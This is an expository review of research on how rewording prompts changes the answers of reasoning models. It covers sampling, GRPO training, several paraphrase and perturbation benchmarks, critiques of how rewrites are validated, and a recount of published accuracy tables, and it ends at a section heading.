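# Making reasoning models robust to changes in prompt wording

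## Reasoning models and the effect of rewording

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a language model's answers change when the wording of a question changes but its meaning does not. In one word problem, the task is to find how many helpers are needed to make 20 large cakes and 700 small ones in 3 hours, if each helper makes either 2 large cakes or 35 small ones an hour. One wording starts with a clumsy line ("Assistants are needed to prepare for preparation"), lists the facts in separate sentences, and puts the question last. Another drops the first line and combines the same facts into one long question. The answer to both is 10, since in three hours a helper makes 6 large cakes or 105 small ones, and 20/6 + 700/105 = 10. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave both wordings, with the same five answer options, to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model. Over repeated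 attempts, the model chose the right option 20% of the time with the first wording, where its most frequent answer was 8, and 80% of the time with the second.

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old and its scores are out of date, but rewording also affects reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps are supposed to lead from the content of the problem to its answer, so rewording a problem without changing its content should not change the answer.

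### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including the question and any instructions or worked examples. From the prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Rewording a question changes the tokens in the prompt and so can change the probabilities of every token that follows. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that two prompts with the same meaning will lead to the same answer, so a model that answers both the same way has learned to do so in training.

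Sampling is the step in which the model picks a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and at zero the model always picks that token. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and drew 40 answers to each problem. The 20% and 80% above are solve rates, their term for the share of those answers that are correct. Two runs on the same prompt can give different answers, so one changed answer after one rewrite is not enough to show that the wording had an effect.

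Most published results use a coarser figure, pass@1 accuracy, which is the share of problems that a model gets right with its first answer. For programming problems, "right" usually means that the program passes every test supplied with the problem, as in *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Break-the-Chain*. If the model samples its answers, expected pass@1 is the average solve rate across problems. The cake problem therefore counts as 0.2 in that average in one wording and 0.8 in the other, and a benchmark that uses only one wording of each problem will include only one of those rates.

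A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. For the cake problem, a good chain of thought would work out what one helper can make in three hours, divide each order by that amount and add the results. Chain of thought began as a way of writing prompts. In 2022, researchers found that models did much better at arithmetic when the prompt included a few worked solutions, as Manik and Wang (2026) recount in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*. This is called few-shot prompting. Soon afterwards, other researchers got models to work step by step from zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples, just by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step".

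Later models need no such phrase. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to a range of current models without asking for steps, and every model wrote them anyway. Companies now sell this behavior as a product feature. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) use "reasoning model" for OpenAI's models with adjustable effort, and add that the term implies nothing about whether a machine truly thinks. A model computes each step from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so a misreading of the question in the first line can carry through to the answer.

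### How training shapes the answer

A model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts $x$ with reference answers $y$ and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make each reference answer more probable, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

over the collection. Li and colleagues used this method to teach a small model to rewrite mathematics questions, starting from 2,000 examples that a stronger model had produced. The objective covers the prompts in the collection and no others. If a question appears there in one wording, any benefit to its other wordings has to come from generalisation.

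Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does without reference answers to imitate. The model writes its own answers, a program checks each final result against a known solution or a set of tests, and the outcome of the check becomes the reward, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A widely used algorithm for this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt the model samples a group of $K$ answers. Answer $k$ earns reward $R_k$, and its score, called the advantage, is

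$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

so each answer competes with the model's other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the group for the cake problem has ten answers. In the first wording about two of them will be right, which gives a mean reward of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Each right answer then scores +2 and each wrong one −0.5. In the second wording about eight are right, and the scores are +0.5 and −2. A rare success counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure.

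Training then makes answers with positive scores more probable and answers with negative scores less so. To stop one batch from moving the model too far, the algorithm compares the probability of the text under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote it. Call this ratio $\rho$. The quantity to maximise is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

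where the clip function holds $\rho$ inside a narrow band around 1, so that pushing an answer further in the favoured direction earns nothing once the ratio has left the band. GRPO computes the ratio token by token. Li and colleagues trained their question-rewriter with a later relative, GSPO, which keeps the group score but computes one ratio for the whole answer. Their rewards came from two other models, one ranking difficulty and one checking correctness, so the group score does not depend on having an answer key.

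Under this formula, a group of answers provides no training signal if all of them are right or all are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean. Each wording of a problem is a separate prompt with its own group, so the standard recipe never compares answers across wordings. If a model always solves one wording and never solves another, neither group provides a signal, even though the model is clearly sensitive to the wording. When the reward checks only the final result, the recipe also doesn't grade the intermediate steps.

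### From prompt formats to reasoning models

The early evidence concerned layout more than language. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested few-shot prompts on 53 tasks with short fixed answers, varying only the formatting: the separator after a label such as "Passage", the label's capitalization, the spacing between fields, and the numbering of options. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and the worst was 7.5 accuracy points. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the gap was as large as 76 points. Using larger models, adding examples, or training models to follow instructions did not remove the gap. A format that suited one model did not reliably suit another, so an arbitrary choice of punctuation could determine which of two models scored higher. These results are dated,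 because the models are from 2023 or before and the tasks required only a label, with no working.

Zhou and colleagues tested paraphrases rather than format changes and let the model reason step by step. They had GPT-3.5-turbo reword grade-school math problems and then solve both versions. About 12% of the paraphrases raised the solve rate by more than 25 percentage points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25. These gains and losses partly cancel in an average, so a model's overall accuracy can look steady while its results on individual problems change a lot. In June 2025, Roh and colleagues extended this work to programming problems and reasoning models, and reported large swings in performance under rewrites they described as semantically faithful.

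Results from 2026 are less uniform. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports performance losses of up to about 21% on widely used benchmarks under meaning-preserving changes, and attributes up to half of the variance in performance to them. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) tested eighteen models on questions rewritten in an emotional tone, for example as a student's rant about a teacher that kept all the exam marks. Accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points. Neutral paraphrases caused no such fall, which is evidence that rewording does not always reduce accuracy.

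Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, looked at individual answers instead of averages. They asked nine models about theorems whose standard statements had passed Lean, a proof-checking language, and kept the 43 that every model had judged correctly in standard form. Equivalent rewordings flipped the answer on 2 of these theorems (4.7%) for DeepSeek V3 and 18 (41.9%) for Claude Haiku 4.5. Only two of the nine were reasoning models, so the results are stronger evidence about language models in general than about reasoning models.

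*Magenta* (2026) reports the newest figures, from September, for two reasoning models. On paraphrased problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% for K2-Horizon-375B and from 80.0% to 70.0% for the 7B model in the same family. The competition has 30 problems, so the larger model solved one fewer and the smaller model three fewer. This is thin evidence, because a difference of one problem could easily arise without any rewording.

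The prompting method also still matters. Manik and Wang tested seven open reasoning models with zero-shot, chain-of-thought and few-shot prompts, and the models' ranking changed with the type of prompt. Afridi and colleagues list prompt sensitivity among the limitations that have persisted from GPT-3 through GPT-5. Rewording still affects reasoning models, but the size of the effect varies too much with the model and the kind of rewrite to be summarized in a single figure.

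### "Reasoning alignment" and the argument from changed answers

Roh and colleagues ended their abstract by calling for more principled approaches to "reasoning alignments" and prompt robustness. They did not define "reasoning alignments", and the term has no settled meaning. In AI safety, "alignment" mostly means that a system does what people intend. The subtitle of *RoParQ* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for training a model to cope with paraphrased questions. Here, reasoning alignment means that a model's intermediate steps follow the logic of the problem and stay equivalent, though not necessarily word for word, when the wording changes. A chain of thought that reaches 10 helpers from the hourly output, the three hours and the two orders has this property if the model does the same calculations for both wordings. A lucky guess at the right option does not have it, and neither does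 a model that consistently gives the wrong answer, 8, to both wordings.

Most of this research relies on an argument that papers seldom state in full. The argument starts from the observation that a model's answers change when researchers reword its prompts.

1. A reasoner's answer depends only on the content of the problem.
2. The rewrites preserve that content.
3. The rewrites, and not chance, cause the changed answers.

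Therefore the model does not reason from content alone.

Premise 1 is a claim about what reasoning is. *CogMath* (2025) applies it to people, stating that someone who truly understands a mathematical problem will still understand it after its wording or sentence structure changes. Zhou and colleagues apply the same intuition to difficulty, expecting a problem's semantic information to determine how hard it is and its surface form to matter only marginally.

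Premise 2 is that the person or other language model that rewrote the question did not change the task or its correct answer. Premise 3 is the causal claim that the answers would not have changed in the same way if the researchers had run the original prompt again.

Roh and colleagues open their paper by asking whether models truly reason or merely exploit shallow statistical patterns. The conclusion does not fully answer that question, because it could be true of a model that works mostly from a problem's content and is only occasionally influenced by its phrasing.

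## When two prompts ask the same question

Premise 2 of the argument from changed answers is that the rewrites preserve the content of the problem. If they don't, a changed answer may be the right answer to a different question. Researchers use at least five criteria to decide whether two prompts have the same content, and a pair can meet one criterion but not another.

The weakest criterion is that both prompts have the same correct answer. If $a(q)$ is the correct answer to question $q$, a rewrite $q'$ has to satisfy $a(q') = a(q)$. A programming problem has many correct answers, so the condition becomes $S(q') = S(q)$, where $S(q)$ is the set of all programs that solve $q$. This criterion is far too loose on its own, because "What is 2 × 5?" has the same answer as the cake problem but isn't a rewording of it.

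In *Brittlebench*, a rewrite preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the rewrite removes no information that a reader needs to find it. This definition doesn't forbid adding information, so a rewrite that adds a hint would pass.

Other researchers ask for the same logical structure, meaning that the same steps lead from the facts to the answer. In the cake problem, with $L$ large cakes, $S$ small cakes and $h$ hours, the structure is

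$$\text{helpers} = \frac{L}{2h} + \frac{S}{35h}$$

Give the helpers six hours instead of three and the structure is intact, but the answer is now 5 instead of 10.

Roh and colleagues also want difficulty to stay the same, which requires a measure of difficulty that is independent of the model under test. If "difficulty" just means the model's solve rate, every rewrite that changes accuracy also changes difficulty by definition, and no model could count as sensitive to wording. Using difficulty for people avoids this circularity. Difficulty in this sense can change even when the answer doesn't. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, start from a question about the price of 4 apples at \$3 and 2 oranges at \$5. One of their rewrites lists the quantities as variables and supplies the formula for the total. The answer is still \$22, but the question is easier for people because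 finding the formula was the only reasoning it required. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still got this version wrong.

For the last criterion, a judge, either a person or a language model, reads both prompts and rates how well the second preserves the first. This rating is more a way of applying the other criteria than a criterion of its own, so its meaning depends on what the judge is asked to look for.

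| Pair of prompts | Same answer | Same information | Same structure | Same difficulty for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake problem in its two wordings | yes | yes | yes | roughly |
| Cake problem with 3 hours, then with 6 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cake problem with 3 hours, then with 7 | no | no | almost: the total is 4.29, so the solver has to round up | slightly harder |
| Counting ten cities, then ten chemicals | yes | no | yes | yes |
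| Price of the fruit, without and with the formula | yes | no, the formula is new | yes | easier |

A study of wording needs pairs like the one in the top row. The other pairs can still be informative, but a change in accuracy between their prompts could have causes other than wording.

### The rewrites in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*

Roh and colleagues took 100 problems from LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming tasks. The problems are short exercises in the style of the website LeetCode. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to write seven new versions of each problem. In the researchers' own tests, Llama solved only 19 of the 100 originals, so it was usually rewording a problem it could not solve.

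Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated how well each version preserved the original's logic. The average ratings were as follows.

| Kind of rewrite | Instruction to Llama | Preservation score |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | Frame the problem as an engaging story | 8.89 |
| Gamification | Turn it into a challenge for players or robots | 8.01 |
| Domain shift | Change the subject matter, for example from integers to salaries | 7.07 |
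| Example perturbation | Make the worked examples confusing for a language model | 6.71 |
| Distracting constraints | Add irrelevant but realistic constraints | 3.82 |
| Soft negation | Reverse the task slightly, for example "non-decreasing" for "increasing" | 2.56 |
| Hard negation | Invert the goal, for example "minimize" for "maximize" | 1.83 |

Claude scored the rewrites on a rubric where 8 to 9 means very minor, harmless changes, 6 to 7 means small logical shifts, 4 to 5 means major logical shifts, and 1 to 3 means the core task has changed. Only storytelling and gamification count as harmless on average, although the abstract describes the whole suite as semantically faithful. A set of rewrites that averages 8.89 can still include broken ones, and the researchers plotted the scores against accuracy but didn't use them to exclude any rewrites. Claude 3.7 was also an awkward choice of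 judge, because it was one of the models under test and its accuracy fell furthest.

Distracting constraints are the clearest example of how a rewrite can look harmless and still change the task. Roh and colleagues call these constraints logically inert and give "input is a palindrome" as an example. One of their problems is to count the passengers on a list who are over 60. Suppose the list contains only ages, and a rewrite adds the palindrome constraint, so that the list always reads the same in both directions. A programmer could then count the people over 60 in the first half of the list, double that number, and check the person in the middle separately. This shortcut correctly gives 2 for the ages 75, 40, 75, and it works for every list that the new prompt allows.

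The old tests contain lists that the new prompt rules out. One has passengers aged 75, 92 and 40. The shortcut counts the 75-year-old twice and the 92-year-old once and returns 3, but the expected answer is 2, so a program that is correct for the new prompt fails. If $D$ is the set of inputs that the original prompt allows and $D'$ is the smaller set that the new one allows, every program that is correct on $D$ is also correct on $D'$, but a program that is correct on $D'$ may be wrong on $D$. The new prompt therefore allows more correct programs, but the tests still check for the old set.

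How often this happened is unclear. Most programs would not use such a constraint and would pass as before. But Llama also had instructions to keep the original examples, so a prompt could declare that every input is a palindrome and then show one that isn't. Roh and colleagues found 11 problems that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only after the "distracting" constraint was added, and they suggest that the constraint may have helped by making an unstated assumption explicit.

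Domain shift has a similar weakness, because the new wording can imply facts that the original didn't. One rewrite turns a list of integers into a list of salaries and asks for the number of pairs whose sum is below a threshold. The problem's structure is unchanged, but a reader would reasonably assume that salaries are never negative, and the test still uses the original input, [−1, 1, 2, 3, 1], which now includes a salary of −1.

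### Its accuracy figures

Nine models attempted the rewritten problems. The abstract gives 42.1 percentage points as the largest loss and 35.3 as the largest gain. Claude 3.7 lost 42.1 points under distracting constraints, but the results table shows a larger loss for the same model under domain shift, where it fell 54.3 points, from 90% to 35.66%. Llama, which also wrote the rewrites, gained 35.3 points under example perturbation.

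Other tables break these scores down by difficulty, and the breakdown does not match the totals for rewritten prompts. Under storytelling, Claude 3.7 scored 48.5% on easy problems, 34.0% on medium ones and 47.1% on hard ones, yet its total is 63.35%, which is higher than any average of the three could be. A model also cannot solve 63.35% of 100 problems. These totals must either contain errors or count something other than solved problems, perhaps individual test results. The totals for the original prompts are whole numbers and match their breakdown, so the published gains and losses appear to come from subtracting two different kinds of figures.

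The percentages in the breakdown imply 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems. By that count, Claude 3.7 under storytelling solved 16 easy, 17 medium and 8 hard problems, or 41 in total. The recounted columns here use the same arithmetic for all nine models.

| Model | Original | Storytelling, published total (%) | Storytelling, recounted | Distracting constraints, published total (%) | Distracting constraints, recounted |
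|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 97.37 | 94 | 95.48 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 63.35 | 41 | 47.89 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88 | 91.16 | 81 | 83.84 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 90.38 | 80 | 88.78 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 71 | 82.99 | 67 | 65.06 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | 79.69 | 61 | 65.03 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54 | 70.45 | 48 | 58.44 | 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 57.69 | 34 | 41.04 | 21 |
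| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 44.68 | 22 | 37.59 | 17 |

In the published totals, storytelling helps eight of the nine models. In the recount it hurts seven, and the other two solve two and three more problems, differences that a second run of the same prompts could easily produce. The largest gain shrinks from 35.3 points to 12. Distracting constraints seem to help six models in the published totals but lower every model's score in the recount.

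If the breakdown is right, the paper understates how much the rewrites hurt and greatly overstates how much they help. But the breakdown also appears to contain a copying error. For both Gemini models and Claude 3.7, the medium and hard scores under domain shift are identical to those under distracting constraints, and the easy scores repeat the published totals. All these discrepancies are in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, and a corrected version could resolve them. Until then, the safest reading is that accuracy often fell, though readers can't determine by how much from the published tables.

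Claude 3.7 stands out on either set of figures. It lost about half its score when the problems were retold as stories, a mild change, while Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only one fewer. Roh and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.7's programs for gamified prompts lacked the comments it usually wrote. Their example is again the passenger problem, where each record is a string with the age at a fixed position. The program for the original prompt read the correct two characters, but the one for the rewritten prompt started one place later, which turns an age of 75 into 52. That is a real bug, but the comparison doesn't include the rewritten problem, so readers can't tell whether Llama had described the position differently.

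### The negation tests

Roh and colleagues test the two negation rewrites separately, because a program that solves the original problem should fail the rewritten one. Llama had instructions to update the examples to match the new goal, but the researchers then found that the tests had often kept their old answers.

In the passenger problem, the new goal was to count people aged 60 or under. For the ages 75, 92 and 40, the correct answer is 1. Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote programs that returned 1, and failed because the test's expected answer was still 2. Qwen2.5-Coder kept the old condition and passed. Another problem asked for the sum of the squares of certain list elements, and the rewritten prompt asked for the same sum over the elements the original left out. Llama gave the correct new answer, 9, but failed because the test's expected answer was still 21, while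 DeepSeek-14B solved the old problem and passed.

In a stranger case, the original task was to count pairs of numbers whose chosen digits share no common factor, and the new version asked for pairs whose digits do share one. For the input in the paper's appendix, the original answer is 7 and the new answer is 3. The models were evidently not all graded against the same answer. Llama returned 3 and passed because its test expected 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash also returned 3 but failed because its test expected 0, which is wrong for both versions.

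Roh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores under hard negation do not reflect real ability. They attribute this to misaligned tests, which reward the old answer and so penalize models that read the new question correctly. They still conclude that negation exposes a critical blind spot in how models reason. The scores do not support this conclusion, but some of their examples do, since Gemini 2.5 Flash twice solved the original problem when the prompt asked for the opposite.

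### Changed numbers and changed objects

Roh and colleagues modelled their distracting constraints on GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues. Its creators turned grade-school math problems into symbolic templates, like the formula for the cake problem, and filled in different values, as Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka describe in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026). Accuracy varied substantially between versions of the same problem. Other versions added an irrelevant clause, and Roh and colleagues cite large drops in accuracy for both kinds of change.

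Of these changes, only adding an irrelevant clause keeps the correct answer the same. A model that solves the cake problem for three hours but fails it for six has answered two different questions, one correctly and one incorrectly, which shows that its method doesn't carry over from one set of numbers to another. New numbers can also change the work involved, as in the seven-hour version, where the solver has to round up. Roh and colleagues describe the GSM-Symbolic results as evidence that models are sensitive to surface form when the meaning is unchanged, but that description is wrong for changed numbers. GSM-Symbolic's accuracy figures are out of date because its models date from 2024 or earlier. Its lasting contribution is the idea of keeping a problem's structure fixed while varying its details.

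Ríos-García and colleagues reduced this idea to a single operation. They gave models a list of items separated by vertical bars and asked how many items it contained. The lists had no duplicates and nothing to leave out. Only the kind of item varied: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. They defined a model's semantic gap as the difference between its accuracy on its best kind and on its worst. If $c_k$ is the share of lists of kind $k$ that the model counts correctly, then

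$$\text{gap} = \max_k c_k - \min_k c_k$$

A procedure that actually does the counting should have a gap near zero. The gap was 0.41 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.14 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.06 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The abstract's claim that frontier models vary by over 40% therefore holds for only one of the four models, o3.

The smaller gaps may be due to chance. Every gap is a multiple of 1/80, which suggests 80 lists of each kind. With that many lists, a model with a true accuracy of 50% on all six kinds would still show an average difference of about 0.14 between its best and worst scores. Chance could therefore explain the gaps for DeepSeek and Kimi, but it is a poor explanation for o3's gap.

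The researchers tested several other explanations. Naming the separator in the prompt or wrapping each item in start and end tags made little difference to o3 or Claude, although the tags cut DeepSeek's gap to 0.025. Shuffling the tokens inside each item, which destroys its meaning but leaves the count unchanged, changed accuracy considerably for the stronger model. More reasoning effort tended to widen o3's gap. When the researchers made the lists equal in tokens instead of items, the gap exceeded 0.25 for every model, and they concluded that token counts can't explain it. That control is weaker than it looks, because chemicals and emojis take up different numbers of tokens. Lists with equal tokens therefore contain different numbers of items, and a longer list may be harder to count.

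Counting ten cities and counting ten chemicals take the same operation and give the same answer, but they are different questions. Premise 1 says that a reasoner's answer depends only on the content of the problem. The o3 result is therefore evidence against a stricter version of that premise, in which only the problem's structure may matter, but it is not evidence about wording. It is also relevant to domain shift in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, where a fall in accuracy could come from the new subject matter even if Llama preserved the logic perfectly.

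### How later studies check their rewrites

Two benchmarks from 2026 do more to support premise 2. *Brittlebench* makes most of its changes with simple programs that add typos, spaces or quotation marks, split or merge words, or delete stopwords (short, common words such as "of"). It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write the paraphrases. The typo program must leave equations unchanged.

The team formally checked whether the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted stopwords, split words and merged words) removed anything crucial from the question. Three experts judged 35 examples for each combination of benchmark and change, 840 in all. GPT-5 judged 100 examples per combination, 2,400 in all, and found five failures, which the team reports as a preservation rate of 99.8%. Failures could occur when splitting a phrase such as "greater than" broke a logical condition, or when deleting "of" or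 "to" made a quantity ambiguous.

The agreement figures are less reassuring. GPT-5 and the experts gave the same verdict on 94% of examples. If GPT-5 flagged only about 0.2% of the shared examples, as it did overall, then nearly all of the remaining 6% must be examples that the experts considered damaged and GPT-5 did not. The experts also agreed with one another on only 89%, so at least one of them saw damage far more often than GPT-5 did. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 4 points, a drop that a damage rate of 0.2% could not explain but a rate of 6% might explain in large part.

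The check also covered only multiple-choice benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, splitting words caused a near-total collapse in performance because models copied the broken words into their code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". A reader can skip over a stray space in a history question, but a programming prompt can include names that the program has to reuse exactly, so the same edit may change the task.

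Three experts rated the quality of the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, also rated them, but its ratings correlated only moderately with the experts' (0.447). A quality rating of 4 doesn't establish that the answer is still the same. For the other changes, the team compared the original and altered texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The average similarity was 0.962, where 1 means that the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. But two long problems that differ only in "maximum" and "minimum" would also get similar lists, even though their answers usually differ.

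BenchDrift, a system by Thakur and colleagues, uses language models throughout. One model proposes rewrites, and another, the validator, discards any that no longer have the original answer. The validator checks whether a reader who has only the rewrite would reach that answer. For example, "half an hour" can replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" cannot replace "8 days". On average, about 20 rewrites per problem pass this check.

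This is a better question than a general rating because it requires the rewrite to stand on its own. It is also demanding, because the rewrites include "content removal" and "added ambiguity", and the validator has to catch those that go too far. Two of the paper's examples suggest that it may have missed some. In a problem about the thickness of four books, one rewrite that passed reads "The following book is 5 mm less thick than the next book". The "next book" is meant to be the second one, but a reader could easily take it to be the fourth. Another rewrite breaks the problem into a series of questions. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, replied that it had insufficient information, which Thakur and colleagues count as a failure. The part of the rewrite they print contains no measurements. If the full version had none either, Phi-4 was right and the validator had passed an unanswerable question.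 Of the 32 kinds of rewrite in the study, this one turned the most correct answers into incorrect ones.

A validator given the expected answer may fill in information missing from a rewrite and wrongly accept it, as people often do with a problem they have already solved. It can also discard rewrites that are clear to people but hard for a model, which would make the models under test look more robust than they are.

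Thakur and colleagues tested their instruments by swapping the models used as rewriter, validator and grader. The ranking of the tested models barely changed, but the average share of problems that a model got right in the original wording and wrong in at least one rewrite fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. They describe this 11.9-point shift as within their confidence intervals, although the widest interval they give is ±4.4 points. Changing only the rewriter moved the figure by 1.7 points, while changing the validator and grader together moved it by 9.7. They never swapped those two separately, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the validator. Agreement among models also would not reveal a mistake that all of them make, and the paper includes no comparison with human judgment, which Thakur and colleagues call the most important open question about their exact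 numbers.

Small error rates matter more when a study counts a problem as broken after a single failure. If 2% of rewrites are faulty and the faults are independent, a problem with 20 rewrites has a $1 - 0.98^{20} = 33\%$ chance of containing at least one. Even at 0.2% the chance is 4%.

Faulty rewrites also make up a growing share of the failures as models improve. Suppose again that 2% of rewrites are faulty, and that a strong model fails on all of those and on 2% of the sound ones. About half of its apparent sensitivity to wording then comes from faulty rewrites, even though a random sample of the rewrites would be about 98% sound. Checking only the rewrites that changed the model's answer would find the faulty ones much faster than checking a random sample.

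## Edits that should change the answer

A model that ignores its prompt and always answers 10 gets the cake problem right in both wordings and is perfectly invariant to paraphrase. But it also answers 10 when the helpers have six hours instead of three and the correct answer is 5. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models notice the morally relevant details of a situation, points out that generic, template-like output would likewise get a perfect score for invariance even though it reflects nothing in the prompt.

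Robustness therefore needs a condition for edits that change the meaning as well as one for rewrites that preserve it. Let $f(q)$ be the model's answer to question $q$ and $a(q)$ the correct answer. Let $R(q)$ be the set of meaning-preserving rewrites of $q$, and $E(q)$ the set of edited versions that have a different correct answer. Then

$$\text{Invariance:}\quad f(q') = f(q)\ \text{ for every } q' \in R(q)$$

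$$\text{Responsiveness:}\quad f(q'') \neq f(q)\ \text{ for every } q'' \in E(q)$$

A model that answers everything correctly meets both conditions, but so can a model that is always wrong. Most tests of responsiveness therefore require the new answer to be correct, not just different, so that $f(q'') = a(q'')$, or $f(q'') \in S(q'')$ for a programming problem with many correct solutions. If the model samples its answers, invariance means that $q$ and $q'$ produce the same distribution of final answers, and responsiveness means that the edit moves probability from the old correct answer to the new one. A model shows excessive invariance when it keeps its old answer after an edit has made that answer wrong.

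Take these three prompts.

- **Original:** A stall sells apples at \$2, pears at \$3, mangoes at \$5 and melons at \$6. Ana buys three fruits, all of different kinds. What is the maximum she can spend?
- **Paraphrase:** Ana wants three fruits of different kinds from a stall where an apple costs \$2, a pear \$3, a mango \$5 and a melon \$6. How much could she pay at most?
- **Edit:** The original, with "minimum" in place of "maximum".

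The answer to the original and the paraphrase is 3 + 5 + 6 = \$14. The answer to the edited version is 2 + 3 + 5 = \$10.

| Answers to original, paraphrase and edit | Invariant | Responsive | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 10 | yes | yes | 3 |
| 14, 14, 14 | yes | no | 2 |
| 14, 10, 10 | no | yes | 2 |
| 14, 14, 11 | yes | yes | 2 |
| 10, 10, 14 | yes | yes | 0 |

A benchmark made only of paraphrases would give full marks to a model that answers 14 all three times.

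### Deleted words, jargon and swapped words

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested models on 50 programming problems from LeetCode. They edited each problem in three ways, using up to ten cumulative steps. The first deleted 10% of the words at each step. The second replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones, so that "characters" became "glyphs" and later "phonemes". The third swapped a word that the task depends on, such as "max" for "min". Six models wrote 11,853 programs in total, and the researchers ran them all on the tests for the original problems. After a swap, passing these tests suggests that the model solved the original problem instead of the edited one.

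The researchers ran each series with the original function name in the prompt and again with the neutral name "solved".

| Edit | Passed the original tests, name kept | Passed the original tests, name replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Swapped words | 46% | 34% |

Ismailov and Asanova's main findings need qualifying. They report that when the name was kept, models still passed in 85% of cases after 90% of the prompt was removed, and only 54% of generations reacted to a swapped quantifier.

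The 90% figure may be wrong. As described, each step deletes 10% of the remaining words, so ten steps leave $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the text. The models also failed 8–15% of the unedited problems, so 85% is close to their score with the full text. It also isn't obvious that the models should have failed on the shortened prompts. Shortening a prompt doesn't create a new correct answer, and the instructions demanded code, so the models had no real chance to ask for the missing details and guessing the original task was arguably their best option.

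The 54% probably overstates responsiveness, because any program that fails the old tests counts as a reaction, even if it failed because of an ordinary bug. If the models failed again on the problems they couldn't solve originally, they reacted on only 46–50% of the problems they could solve. The figure also appears to average over prompts with one to ten swapped words. By the tenth swap, most models passed the old tests less than 30% of the time, so the pass rate after a single swap must have been higher than the average of 46%. However, Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some swaps may have left the old program correct. Passing the old tests was not a mistake in those cases, so the models may have done better than this.

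Ismailov and Asanova compared the three reasoning variants among their six models (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with the other three (GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4 without thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They did so only for jargon and swapped words, and only with the function name replaced. The reasoning variants passed the old tests 4.0 points more often after jargon and 1.6 points more often after swapped words, but the second difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that reasoning variants are less sensitive to changes in meaning therefore depends on the jargon results.

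Jargon is a poor test of this. One problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is a run of "non-space characters". If the prompt has "phonemes" instead, splitting the string at spaces is still the most sensible reading, and every model did that. The reasoning variants may also have passed more often because they write better programs. Only the two versions of Sonnet 4 come close to a comparison of one model with and without reasoning.

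The drop from 85% to 65% shows that the function name supplied much of the missing information, but the models could have used the name without recalling the problems from their training data. A programmer who sees a function called "countVowels" that takes a string can write it without having seen the problem. Recall would be the better explanation if the programs reproduced details that the prompt no longer contained, such as an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. Ismailov and Asanova did not check for this, and they used only published problems, so their results can't separate recall from inference.

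### Small edits to well-known problems

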